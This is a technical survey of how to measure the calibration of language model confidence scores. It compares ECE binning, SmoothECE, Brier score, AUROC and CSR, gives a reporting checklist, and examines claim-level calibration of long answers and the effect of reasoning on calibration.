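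Equal-count bins work less well when many scores are identical. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, compared with 22.7% for GPT-4o and 0.1% for Llama 3.1 405B. If a tester splits GPT-4o Mini's scores into ten equal groups, four contain only 1.0, leaving six for the rest. Keeping identical scores together is better. Müller and colleagues did this for answer agreement, which can take only a few values when there are ten samples per question. They centred one bin on each possible value.

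Another option, ECE-sweep, chooses the number of bins from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration results. ECE-sweep keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises with confidence from each bin to the next. It would not separate the answers at 0.69 and 0.71 in the contrived example, because accuracy falls from 80% to 60% between them. This is sensible if such a fall is usually noise, but it would hide a real drop in accuracy at higher confidence.

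Błasiok and Nakkiran do away with the bins. At each point *t* on the confidence scale, their SmoothECE averages the difference between outcome and confidence over the nearby answers, with less weight for answers further away:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, f_i)\,(y_i - f_i) \right| dt$$

Here $f_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. $K_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weight of width $\sigma$. The method sets the width from the data, and the width grows with the calibration error.

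Smoothing prevents tiny changes in a model's scores from causing large jumps in ECE. Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 0.500 and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. Now raise the score of each right answer to 0.501 and lower the score of each wrong one to 0.499. If a bin edge lies at 0.500, one bin is now 100% correct and the other 0% correct, and the ECE jumps to about 0.50. SmoothECE hardly changes, because tiny adjustments to the scores would restore calibration. A model with a SmoothECE of 0.10 can be made perfectly calibrated by changing its scores by no more than 0.10 on average. In Błasiok and Nakkiran's illustration, the same data have an ECE of 0.161 with 15 bins and a SmoothECE of 0.138 ± 0.016.

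Two SmoothECE figures are comparable only if they use the same rule for the smoothing width. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes the width at 0.05, instead of setting it from the data, to stay closer to earlier results from bins 0.05 wide. Smoothing doesn't help with the model that always gives 0.66, because its SmoothECE is also 0. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly criticizes SmoothECE diagrams for not showing sharpness (roughly, how informative the scores are), which makes it hard to choose between two recalibration methods that both look well calibrated.

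### Measures to put beside ECE

The Brier score needs no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - y_i)^2$$

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The 1,000 answers in the table have a Brier score of 0.2185. If the model gave every answer a probability of 0.66, the score would be slightly worse, at 0.2244.

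The Murphy decomposition shows where a Brier score comes from. With $\bar{y}$ for the overall accuracy, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}_m - \bar{y}\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

This decomposition is exact when all the answers in each bin have the same score, and approximate otherwise. The calibration term, which many papers call "reliability", is a squared version of ECE, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin departs from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the model is right. For the 1,000 answers, calibration is 0.0185, resolution is 0.0244 and uncertainty is 0.2244. Giving every answer a score of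 0.66, the overall accuracy, would remove the calibration error but also all the resolution.

On the 842 questions, the consensus score had the lowest Brier score of the three signals because its better resolution more than made up for its higher ECE. Its resolution was 0.064, about twice that of stated confidence, and its calibration term was only 0.008.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between tests, or between models that differ in accuracy. A model that is right 5% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.05 has a Brier score of 0.05, while one that is right half the time and always gives 0.50 has a score of 0.25, though neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues saw this problem in their smallest models, which got nearly every problem wrong on some tasks and could get a very low Brier score by rating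 every answer as almost certainly false.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 answers form 660 × 340 = 224,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the AUROC is 0.68. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing 0.95, 0.75 and 0.35 with 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would leave it at 0.68 but raise the ECE from 0.13 to 0.32.

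Accuracy at a given coverage helps a user decide how far down the confidence ranking to accept answers. Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of the most confident *q* per cent of answers, and the share of answers a system can keep while staying above a target accuracy. If the model in the example answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, it would be 80% accurate. Accuracy falls to 72.5% at 80% coverage and to 66% at full coverage. Like AUROC, this measure ignores the values of the scores.

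Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps in the bins, averages them, and takes the square root. It is therefore the square root of the calibration term above, and penalises a few large gaps more than many small ones. For example, a model that is off by 0.05 in every bin has the same ECE, 0.05, as one that is perfectly calibrated on 900 answers and off by 0.50 on the other 100. Their root-mean-square errors are 0.05 and 0.16. Kadavath and colleagues thought root-mean-square error had a better theoretical basis than ECE, but reported both because other papers seldom used it.

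### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Even a squared gap counts the same at every level of confidence. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that it should not. At a confidence of 0.55, a gap of 0.05 means an error rate of 50% instead of 45%. At 0.95 the same gap means 10% instead of 5%, twice as many mistakes as the user expects. They propose the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), which weights each wrong answer by the inverse of the error rate that its confidence implies:

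$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,:\, \text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1 - f_i}$$

A calibrated model makes one mistake in every 20 answers it gives at 0.95 confidence, so each mistake at that level counts as 20 answers. A mistake at 0.75 counts as four. In the example, the 100 mistakes at 0.95 count as 2,000 answers, the 120 at 0.75 as 480, and the 120 at 0.35 as about 185. A calibrated model would give about 2,665 answers in making these mistakes, but this model gave only 1,000. The CSR is the ratio of the two, 2.66. A calibrated model scores about 1, and a higher value is a sign of overconfidence.

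CSR is sensitive to rare, very confident mistakes that barely change ECE. One wrong answer at 0.9999 among 1,000 adds at most 0.001 to ECE but 10 to CSR. Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested CSR on 15 datasets with XGBoost, a standard classifier built from decision trees. With the raw scores, CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1 on six datasets. This was true of three datasets after Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and 11 after isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. Isotonic regression is good at reducing ECE, but it can assign a confidence of exactly 1. About two of the 15 datasets would exceed the threshold by chance even if all were calibrated, so the count of three after Platt scaling is close to what calibrated scores would give.

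The paper also converts CSR into a "risk probability", which is easy to misread. A value of 99% means that a calibrated model would produce a CSR that high only about 1% of the time, not that the model has a 99% chance of being overconfident.

CSR is undefined when any wrong answer has a confidence of 1, which is a problem for language models because their stated confidence is often 100%. A tester has to cap the scores below 1, and CSR can depend heavily on the cap. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out. If half the answers have a confidence of 0.90 and are 80% correct, and the other half have a confidence of 0.50 and are all correct, CSR is exactly 1, while ECE is 0.30. The published tests used classifiers and synthetic scores rather than generated text. For now CSR seems most useful as an extra check where a confident mistake would have serious consequences.

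The table compares the model in the example with two alternatives that give the same 1,000 answers. One always assigns a confidence of 0.66, and the other replaces the confidences 0.95, 0.75 and 0.35 with the true accuracies, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40.

| Measure | Original scores | Always 0.66 | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.219 | 0.224 | 0.200 |
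| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| CSR | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |

Only the Brier score by itself puts the three in a sensible order. ECE and AUROC together also separate them, and show more clearly what is wrong with each.

### The chosen answer or every option

On multiple-choice questions, a tester can score only the option the model chose or treat every option as a separate prediction. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.90, splits the remaining 0.10 evenly among the other three, and is right 70% of the time. Scoring only the chosen option gives an ECE of 0.20. Scoring every option adds 300 predictions at about 0.03, of which 30, or 10%, are correct. The gap for these added predictions is about 0.07, which brings the ECE over all 400 predictions down to 0.10, half the original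 value for the same answers.

The two figures are not comparable, and papers don't always make clear which they use. Kadavath and colleagues' charts include every option, but their ECE covers only the likeliest one, so a reader can't work out the ECE from the charts. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plots only the selected answer. On US medical licensing exam questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time. The software that Müller and colleagues released for their test of label probabilities has a setting for choosing between the two forms. In their test of long answers, they asked about each option in a separate prompt, so accuracy there is the share of true-or-false judgements that were correct, not the share of questions answered correctly.

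### What to report

Put together, these problems suggest a procedure that needs little more than the data a tester already has.

1. Use the same questions for every model or method. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) keeps only those for which every method has a result. Report the number of questions, the number of answers to each, and the accuracy. With ten bins, about 1,000 answers is a reasonable minimum, since it leaves around 100 in each equal-count bin.
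2. State where the confidence score comes from, including the full prompt, and whether the score covers the chosen answer or every option.
3. Choose the bins before looking at the results. Ten equal-count bins are a sensible default, with identical scores kept together. Then repeat the calculation with another number of bins or with SmoothECE. If the order of two models changes, the data don't show which is better calibrated.
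4. Give a bootstrap interval. Draw a new set of questions of the same size from the original set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Recalculate the ECE, repeat this 1,000 times, as Müller and colleagues did, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If there are several answers to each question, draw whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.
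5. Work out how much ECE chance alone would produce. Keep the scores, mark each answer right at random with a probability equal to its score, and recalculate. The bootstrap can't replace this step, because ECE is never negative and even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an interval above zero.
6. Show the reliability diagram, with the number of answers in each bin.
7. Add a measure of discrimination, preferably AUROC, and the Brier score if there is room.

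The entry for the 1,000 answers in the example would list an accuracy of 66%, an ECE of 0.13 for the chosen answer (95% interval roughly 0.10 to 0.16, with about 0.015 expected by chance), an AUROC of 0.68, and a Brier score of 0.219.

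## Measuring calibration in paragraphs, claim by claim

The calculations so far require every answer to be either right or wrong, but a paragraph is often right in some places and wrong in others. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response with four claims, three of them correct. A reader who sees only a confidence of 0.7 for the whole response can't tell which claim to check.

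A single confidence score for a long answer is ambiguous. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a score of 70% could mean a 70% chance that the whole answer is correct, or certainty that 70% of it is correct. On the first reading, good long answers get low scores. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, has only a 67% chance of being entirely true.

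Errors can cancel out under the second reading. Suppose a biography has ten claims, five with a confidence of 0.90 and five with 0.30, and three claims in each group are true. The average confidence is 0.60 and six of the ten claims are true, so the paragraph looks perfectly calibrated, even though confidence is 0.30 too high in the first group and 0.30 too low in the second.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) found a higher expected calibration error (ECE) for separate claims than for whole answers. For biographies by Llama 3 8B Instruct, the paper's best confidence score had an ECE of 0.100 over separate claims. The ECE was 0.056 when the same scores were averaged within each biography and compared with its share of true claims. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, the ECE was 0.085 for claims and 0.030 for answers. Much of the difference is probably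 due to averaging, which lets overconfidence in some claims cancel underconfidence in others.

### The CaT tasks

The eight tasks that Liu and colleagues assembled form a benchmark called CaT.

| Task | What the model writes | Average tokens | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | A short answer to a question from Google searches | 2.2 | 1,000 |
| SciQ | A short answer to a science exam question | 1.5 | 1,000 |
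| TriviaQA | A short answer to a trivia question | 2.3 | 1,000 |
| WikiQA | A sentence answering a factual question | 25.7 | 293 |
| TruthfulQA | A sentence answering a question that invites a common misconception | 35.5 | 420 |
| QAMPARI | A list of correct answers | 26.5 | 1,000 |
| BioGen | A short biography | 77.3 | 183 |
| WikiGen | An encyclopaedia-style description | 104.0 | 100 |

The lengths are those of the reference answers, except for BioGen and WikiGen, which have none. For those two, Liu and colleagues measured paragraphs written by Llama 2 7B. (They also list a maximum of 24 tokens for TruthfulQA, which is below the average, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.)

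Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts include 15 worked examples for the phrase and sentence tasks and five for BioGen and WikiGen. The paragraph-level prompts were too long for GPT-2 XL, so it has no results at that level.

When an answer is a phrase or sentence, GPT-4 checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. QAMPARI's lists split easily into items, which can be compared with the known answers. The biographies and descriptions need a longer procedure.

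### Four steps on one biography

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist born in Kraków in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry." She was born in Warsaw, but everything else is true.

1. **Extract the claims.** GPT-3.5 gets the paragraph with an instruction to break it down into independent facts. Here it might return six.
2. **Map each claim to its source text.** GPT-3.5 then looks for the segment of the paragraph that expresses each claim. It may reword the segment, so Liu and colleagues select the sentence in the paragraph that has the longest string in common with its reply.
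3. **Average the token probabilities there.** The claim's confidence score is the geometric mean over that sentence. If every word is one token with a probability of 0.90, except "Kraków" at 0.30, the first sentence scores 0.82 and the second 0.90.
4. **Check the claim.** A search program retrieves relevant Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4 decides whether they support the claim. Any claim without support counts as wrong.

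| Claim | Sentence | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was a physicist | First | 0.82 | Yes |
| Curie was a chemist | First | 0.82 | Yes |
| Curie was born in Kraków | First | 0.82 | No |
| Curie was born in 1867 | First | 0.82 | Yes |
| Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics | Second | 0.90 | Yes |
| Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry | Second | 0.90 | Yes |

The tester adds these six claims to those from all the other biographies and calculates ECE the same way as for short answers. A biography with many claims therefore affects the result more than one with few.

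### Errors in splitting and mapping

The accuracy of a paragraph depends on how the extractor divides it into claims. Divided into six claims, the Curie biography is 83% correct. If the extractor makes one claim of the two professions, one of the two prizes, and one of the place and year of birth, the same text is 67% correct. Two models are comparable only if the same extractor, with the same prompt, has processed both models' answers.

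Vague writing also raises accuracy. "Curie was born in Europe" is less likely to be wrong than "Curie was born in Warsaw", but each counts as one claim. Researchers should therefore report the number of claims per answer, and some measure of how specific they are, alongside accuracy.

The mapping step has a more serious flaw. All four claims in the first sentence get a confidence of 0.82, including the false one, although the model gave "Kraków" a probability of only 0.30. A system that sends claims below 0.80 to a person for review would send none of them. If the procedure scored only the words "born in Kraków", that claim would get 0.62 and the system would send it for review. A confidence score computed over whole sentences can't separate a true claim from a false one in the same sentence, however good the token probabilities are. This flaw mainly affects discrimination and may barely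 change ECE.

Other methods score the claim directly and need no mapping. *Atomic Calibration* tries several on seven open-weight models. One draws extra answers to the same prompt and takes the share of them that support the claim, as judged by another language model. Another is P(True), applied to one claim at a time. A third asks for a rating from 0 to 10. For Llama 3 8B Instruct's biographies, the results were:

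| Confidence score for each claim | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extra answers that support it | 0.100 | 0.83 |
| P(True) on the claim alone | 0.326 | 0.75 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.71 |
| Supporting answers as a share of those that support or contradict it | 0.374 | 0.64 |

The method in the last row leaves out extra answers that don't mention the claim, and it does much worse. This is probably because extra answers seldom contradict an invented detail and usually omit it, so an omission is useful evidence against the claim. An omission can also mislead, because a short biography may leave out a true but minor fact. On LongFact, the rating had a lower ECE than the share of supporting answers (0.035 against 0.085), but it was still worse at ranking claims (0.67 against 0.77).

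Abbasli and colleagues combine agreement between samples with a second signal, which for closed models is stated confidence. For GPT-4o, they report an ECE of 0.006 on TriviaQA and 0.412 on TruthfulQA. They attribute the TruthfulQA result to false premises, which lead the model to make wrong claims confidently. That is plausible, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the TriviaQA figure used only agreement and the TruthfulQA figure only stated confidence. The very low ECE on TriviaQA also came with weaker discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.77 for GPT-4o's ordinary answer probabilities.

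### Errors by the judge

Few testers can afford to have people check thousands of claims, so model judges remain common. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to label the claims in long answers. Even completely random mistakes by the judge change the measured calibration.

Suppose the judge gives the wrong mark to 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. In a group of claims that is 90% correct, it accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so the measured accuracy is

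$$0.90 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.82.$$

A perfectly calibrated model will appear overconfident by 8 points on these claims. A group of claims that is 10% correct will appear 18% correct, which looks like underconfidence, and a group that is 50% correct will still appear 50% correct. If the model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the judge's errors alone produce an ECE of 0.05.

Mistakes in only one direction have a different effect. Liu and colleagues count a claim as wrong when the retrieved passages don't support it, so a true claim is marked wrong if those passages lack the relevant facts. If this happens to 10% of true claims and the judge never accepts a false one, a calibrated model's measured accuracy falls to 81% in the 90% group and 45% in the 50% group, making it look overconfident at every level.

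A tester can correct for both kinds of mistake by having people mark a random sample of the claims. If the judge accepts a share *u* of true claims and a share *v* of false ones, and the measured accuracy of a group is *m*, its true accuracy is

$$a = \frac{m - v}{u - v}.$$

This gives 0.90 again when *u* = 0.90, *v* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.82. The correction works only if the judge is equally reliable at every level of confidence, so the sample should include claims from each level. A judge that accepts false claims more often when they are fluent and confident would make a model look better calibrated than it is.

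Marking errors also lower measured discrimination. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, calculate that randomly mismarking 10% of claims would reduce a perfect AUROC to 0.90 when half the claims are true. By the same formula, 0.80 would become 0.74, while 0.50 would stay the same. Marking errors therefore narrow the AUROC gap between good and mediocre confidence scores.

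### Claims from the same paragraph

A model may get most of a biography wrong because it confuses two people with the same name, or nearly all of it right because it knows a famous subject well. The claims in a paragraph therefore provide less information about calibration than the same number of unrelated claims.

Suppose each of the 183 BioGen biographies contained 20 claims, for a total of 3,660, and the correlation between the marks of two claims from the same biography were 0.2. For estimating accuracy, the 3,660 claims would give only about as much information as 760 independent ones, because the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The correct interval would be about 2.2 times as wide as one that treats the claims as independent. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole biographies, with all their claims. This leaves only 100 units to draw from in WikiGen.

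Errors can also cause further errors. Amit and colleagues tested this by having a model write out the complement of a DNA sequence, replacing A with T, C with G, and vice versa. They edited earlier letters in the model's answer and had it write a later letter again. Turning right letters into wrong ones lowered the chance of a right answer by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting wrong ones raised it by 12, even though the correct letter depends only on the input. The edits were random, so naturally occurring mistakes may have a larger or smaller effect.

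### Grading the answer as a whole

Huang and colleagues grade the whole answer, for example from 0 to 5, instead of marking it right or wrong. The model's confidence is a set of probabilities, one for each grade, such as a 60% chance that the answer deserves a 4 and a 40% chance that it deserves a 5. They obtain these probabilities by having the model grade its answer repeatedly or by measuring how similar the answer is to other answers sampled from the model.

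Their version of ECE, called ECE-M, measures calibration separately for each grade *s* and weights the results by how often answers earn that grade:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_s \Pr(Y = s) \times \text{ECE}(s)$$

ECE-M can also make a useless confidence score look good. Suppose 20% of answers earn each grade from 1 to 5 and none earns a 0, but the model always assigns a probability of 1 to grade 0. For each grade from 1 to 5, the model's probability is 0 and the true share is 0.20, so the gap is 0.20. The gap at grade 0 is 1, but it has no weight because no answer earns that grade. The ECE-M is therefore 0.20, although the model predicts the wrong grade for every answer.

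Huang and colleagues found something close to this when they tested five models. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, a score from sentence probabilities put nearly all its weight on the lowest grade. Its ECE-M was 0.282, slightly better than the 0.290 for repeated self-grading, but its correlation with the actual grades was only 0.007, compared with 0.163 for self-grading. They therefore report ECE-M alongside correlation and a measure of how well the score selects good answers.

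Similarity between samples did best on ASQA, with an ECE-M of 0.183 and a correlation of 0.468. On news summaries, similarity did worse than self-grading, with an ECE-M of 0.645 compared with 0.152, perhaps because two good summaries can include different details.

Grades suit summaries and explanations, where relevance and clarity matter as well as facts. They still need a judge, and GPT-4 was far from a perfect one on ASQA. Its grades had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with 0.48 for the task's usual automatic measure. A grade also doesn't show which sentence is wrong, so readers who want to know what to check still need claim-level calibration.

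### Confidence written into the text

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a paragraph by what a reader can infer from it. Suppose a biography says that Curie was probably born in Warsaw, with 70% confidence, but possibly in Kraków. A reader asked for her birthplace would give Warsaw a probability of about 0.70. The model is calibrated for that reader if such forecasts are right about 70% of the time. The tester can then calculate ECE from the probability the reader gives the most likely answer, without token probabilities.

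Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write this way, rewarding paragraphs that led a simulated reader to good forecasts. Readers of its paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from a version trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were about as accurate or more accurate. Results with human readers closely matched those with a language model as the reader. The researchers told both kinds of reader to ignore what they already knew, so the test doesn't show how people combine a model's stated uncertainty with their own knowledge.

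Band and colleagues also tested the model on biographies of 500 people, a task it had not seen in training. Claude 2 split each biography into claims, removed subjective ones, checked the rest against Wikipedia and assigned numbers to phrases such as "I believe". Across all the claims, the newly trained model again had a lower ECE than the version trained for accuracy. But they note that it tends to make less precise claims, which helps its accuracy.

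This approach removes the need to trace a claim back to its token probabilities, but one confidence statement can still cover several claims. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave a single confidence of 75% that he had been chief designer at teams like Ferrari and McLaren. If he had worked for only one of them, that 75% would cover both a true claim and a false one. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this by having the model write separate claims, each with its own confidence, before the final answer.

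### Exact answers for every part

Amit and colleagues scored answers without a judge. Their benchmark, SALT, uses computer-generated tasks whose long answers have exactly one correct form. A program extracts the model's final answer, splits it at commas or spaces, and compares each part with the correct part at the same position. If a matrix entry should be 135, both 13 and −135 count as wrong.

| SALT task | What the model writes | Answers | Parts |
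|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from the given formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | The complement of a sequence | 300 | 28,972 |
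| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 |

The main results average these six tasks equally, so the long DNA sequences don't dominate. Two more tasks, mazes and abstract grid puzzles, have separate results because not every model was tested on them. Amit and colleagues count 55 models, 46 open-weight and nine closed, although their list has 64 entries. The list ranges from Qwen models with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

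Exact marking can count correct items as errors because they are in the wrong position. If the correct list is "red blue red green" and the model writes "blue red green", all three words are marked wrong, even though the model only missed the first. Aligning the two lists before marking raised accuracy on all the tasks, especially logic. Amit and colleagues keep the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is still a mistake. That is reasonable for matrices, but in a list of words the rule can make a model look overconfident about items it found correctly.

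Most models were poor at finding their own errors within an answer. When Amit and colleagues compared only parts of the same answer, the AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.70, where 0.50 is chance. Pooling parts from different answers can hide this weakness, because a model can raise its AUROC just by being more confident throughout easy answers than throughout hard ones. Models were clearly better at telling correct from incorrect whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, so a user might learn from their confidence which row to check, but not which entry.

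Confidence from token probabilities beat both P(True) and stated confidence on calibration and discrimination. SALT's ECE figures show the calibration that confidence scores can reach after correction, rather than their original calibration. Many of the scores don't naturally lie between 0 and 1, so Amit and colleagues convert them using marked answers and report the conversion that works best for each measure. The conversion with the lowest ECE made discrimination worse.

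Reasoning models were more accurate and had a lower ECE than instruction-tuned models of the same design and size, but were worse at ranking right parts above wrong ones. It is unclear how much ECE and AUROC changed, because the paper's main text and appendix give different figures. The main text gives a 78.2% increase in accuracy, a 60.8% improvement in ECE and a 23.3% fall in AUROC, while the appendix gives median changes of about 78%, 16% and 5%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.70 would fall to 0.54 using the main text's figure and to about 0.67 using the appendix's. When the reasoning models were also asked to think step by step, the median fall in AUROC increased to about 12%.

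Reasoning seems to improve ECE by raising accuracy. After adjusting for accuracy, Amit and colleagues found no significant effect of reasoning on ECE (an increase of 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.026 to 0.049). Reasoning brought the models' accuracy closer to their already high confidence without making them better at recognising their mistakes.

SALT's tasks involve calculating, copying and searching a given text, and none of the main six requires a model to recall facts about the world. SALT ranked confidence scores in fairly similar order to AIME, a mathematics competition, with line-level correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Its agreement with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was weak. A confidence score that works on SALT therefore still needs a separate test on biographies, where using a judge adds uncertainty.

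## How answer length and step-by-step reasoning change calibration

An answer can be long for different reasons. A model may use more words to say the same thing, writing "It is Astana" instead of "Astana" when asked for the capital of Kazakhstan. It may make many claims in one text, as in a biography. Or it may reason for a page before giving a numerical answer. In papers, "long-form generation" can refer to any of these, and some results look contradictory until the three are separated.

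### Why a base model might be calibrated over meanings

Pretraining teaches a model to predict exact text, so there is no obvious reason for its probabilities to match how often its answers are right in meaning. Preetum Nakkiran and five colleagues at Apple proposed an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (November 2025).

They start by grouping a model's possible outputs by meaning. Suppose a base model answers the question about Kazakhstan with "Astana" 50% of the time, "It is Astana" 20%, "Almaty" 20% and "It is Almaty" 10%. Adding up the wordings gives Astana a probability of 0.70 and Almaty 0.30. In general, if $B(z)$ is the meaning of an output $z$, the probability of meaning $k$ is

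$$\pi(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(z) = k} P(z \mid x).$$

The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely meaning, here 0.70. Answer agreement would give the same figure with unlimited samples.

Now suppose the model has a confidence of 0.70 on many questions, but its leading answer is right on only 60% of them. Its training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the reference text. A simple rule would lower that loss. Wherever confidence is 0.70, multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The leading answer's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the loss falls by an average of

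$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

per question. If the model were calibrated, no rule of this kind, which looks only at the model's confidence, could lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent: a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such rule would improve its loss. A more general version of the proof covers models that are only close to calibrated.

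The argument then assumes that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption, but nobody has proved the assumption for language models. It is plausible because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. People who train image classifiers often care about accuracy instead and keep training while the loss rises, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

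Whether the rule is easy to learn depends on how well the network can predict its own answer. It writes one token at a time, so it has to start applying the rule at the first token. Let $g_i$ be the chance that the finished output will have the leading meaning, given the text up to and including token $i$. If the rule multiplies the leading answer's wordings by a factor $r$, the new token probabilities are

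$$P'(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; P(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \times (1 - g_i + r\,g_i).$$

In the example $r$ is 0.643. If each city name is a single token, the first token changes like this:

| First token | Old probability | Chance that the output names Astana | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Astana" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 |
| "It" | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| "Almaty" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |

The right adjustment for "It" depends on the share of outputs beginning this way that go on to name Astana, which is two-thirds. The network can apply the rule only if it can estimate such figures before it generates the rest of the output. It needs to estimate only the distribution of its own answers, not which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small addition to the network could represent the rule. They don't prove that the network would learn the rule in training,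 so the theory as a whole is still a conjecture.

If the conjecture is right, a base model should be calibrated on questions where it could predict its own spread of answers before writing the first token. For a trivia question, predicting that spread should be about equally easy whether the answer is a word or a sentence. For a long calculation, it is usually impossible because the model has to do the working to arrive at its answer.

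The theory only covers questions that resemble the training text. A base model may well be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, for example, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The theory doesn't rule out calibration after preference or reward training, but it gives no reason to expect it, because such training no longer minimises the next-token loss.

### One-word answers, sentences and worked solutions

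Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain trivia and factual questions, GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics.

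Every prompt included five solved examples in one of three answer styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers varied the grammar of the example sentences so that the model would phrase the same answer in different ways. They drew 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, using a Qwen3 model where comparing strings was not enough. The confidence score was the share of responses in the largest group, and they marked only that group's answer right or wrong.

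| | Trivia and factual questions | GSM8K | OpenMathInstruct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, word or phrase | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Base models, full sentence | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Base models, reasoning | Not tested | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned models, reasoning | Not tested | Underconfident | Overconfident |

A few evaluations depart from the general pattern in the table. Using more words for the same answer did little or no harm to base models' calibration. The same models were calibrated on math problems when they had to answer at once but miscalibrated on those problems when the prompt let them reason, so mathematics by itself wasn't the problem. Reasoning wasn't tested on trivia, so it is hard to say whether it would also harm calibration on questions that need little reasoning.

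Reasoning can make a model appear underconfident because only the most common answer is scored. Suppose that 30 of the 50 responses to each problem reach the right number, and the other 20 make various mistakes and reach different wrong numbers. The most common answer is right every time, so accuracy is 100%, but confidence, the share of responses that give that answer, is only 0.60. Base models that reasoned on GSM8K showed a similar pattern, with a most common answer that was nearly always right but well short of unanimous.

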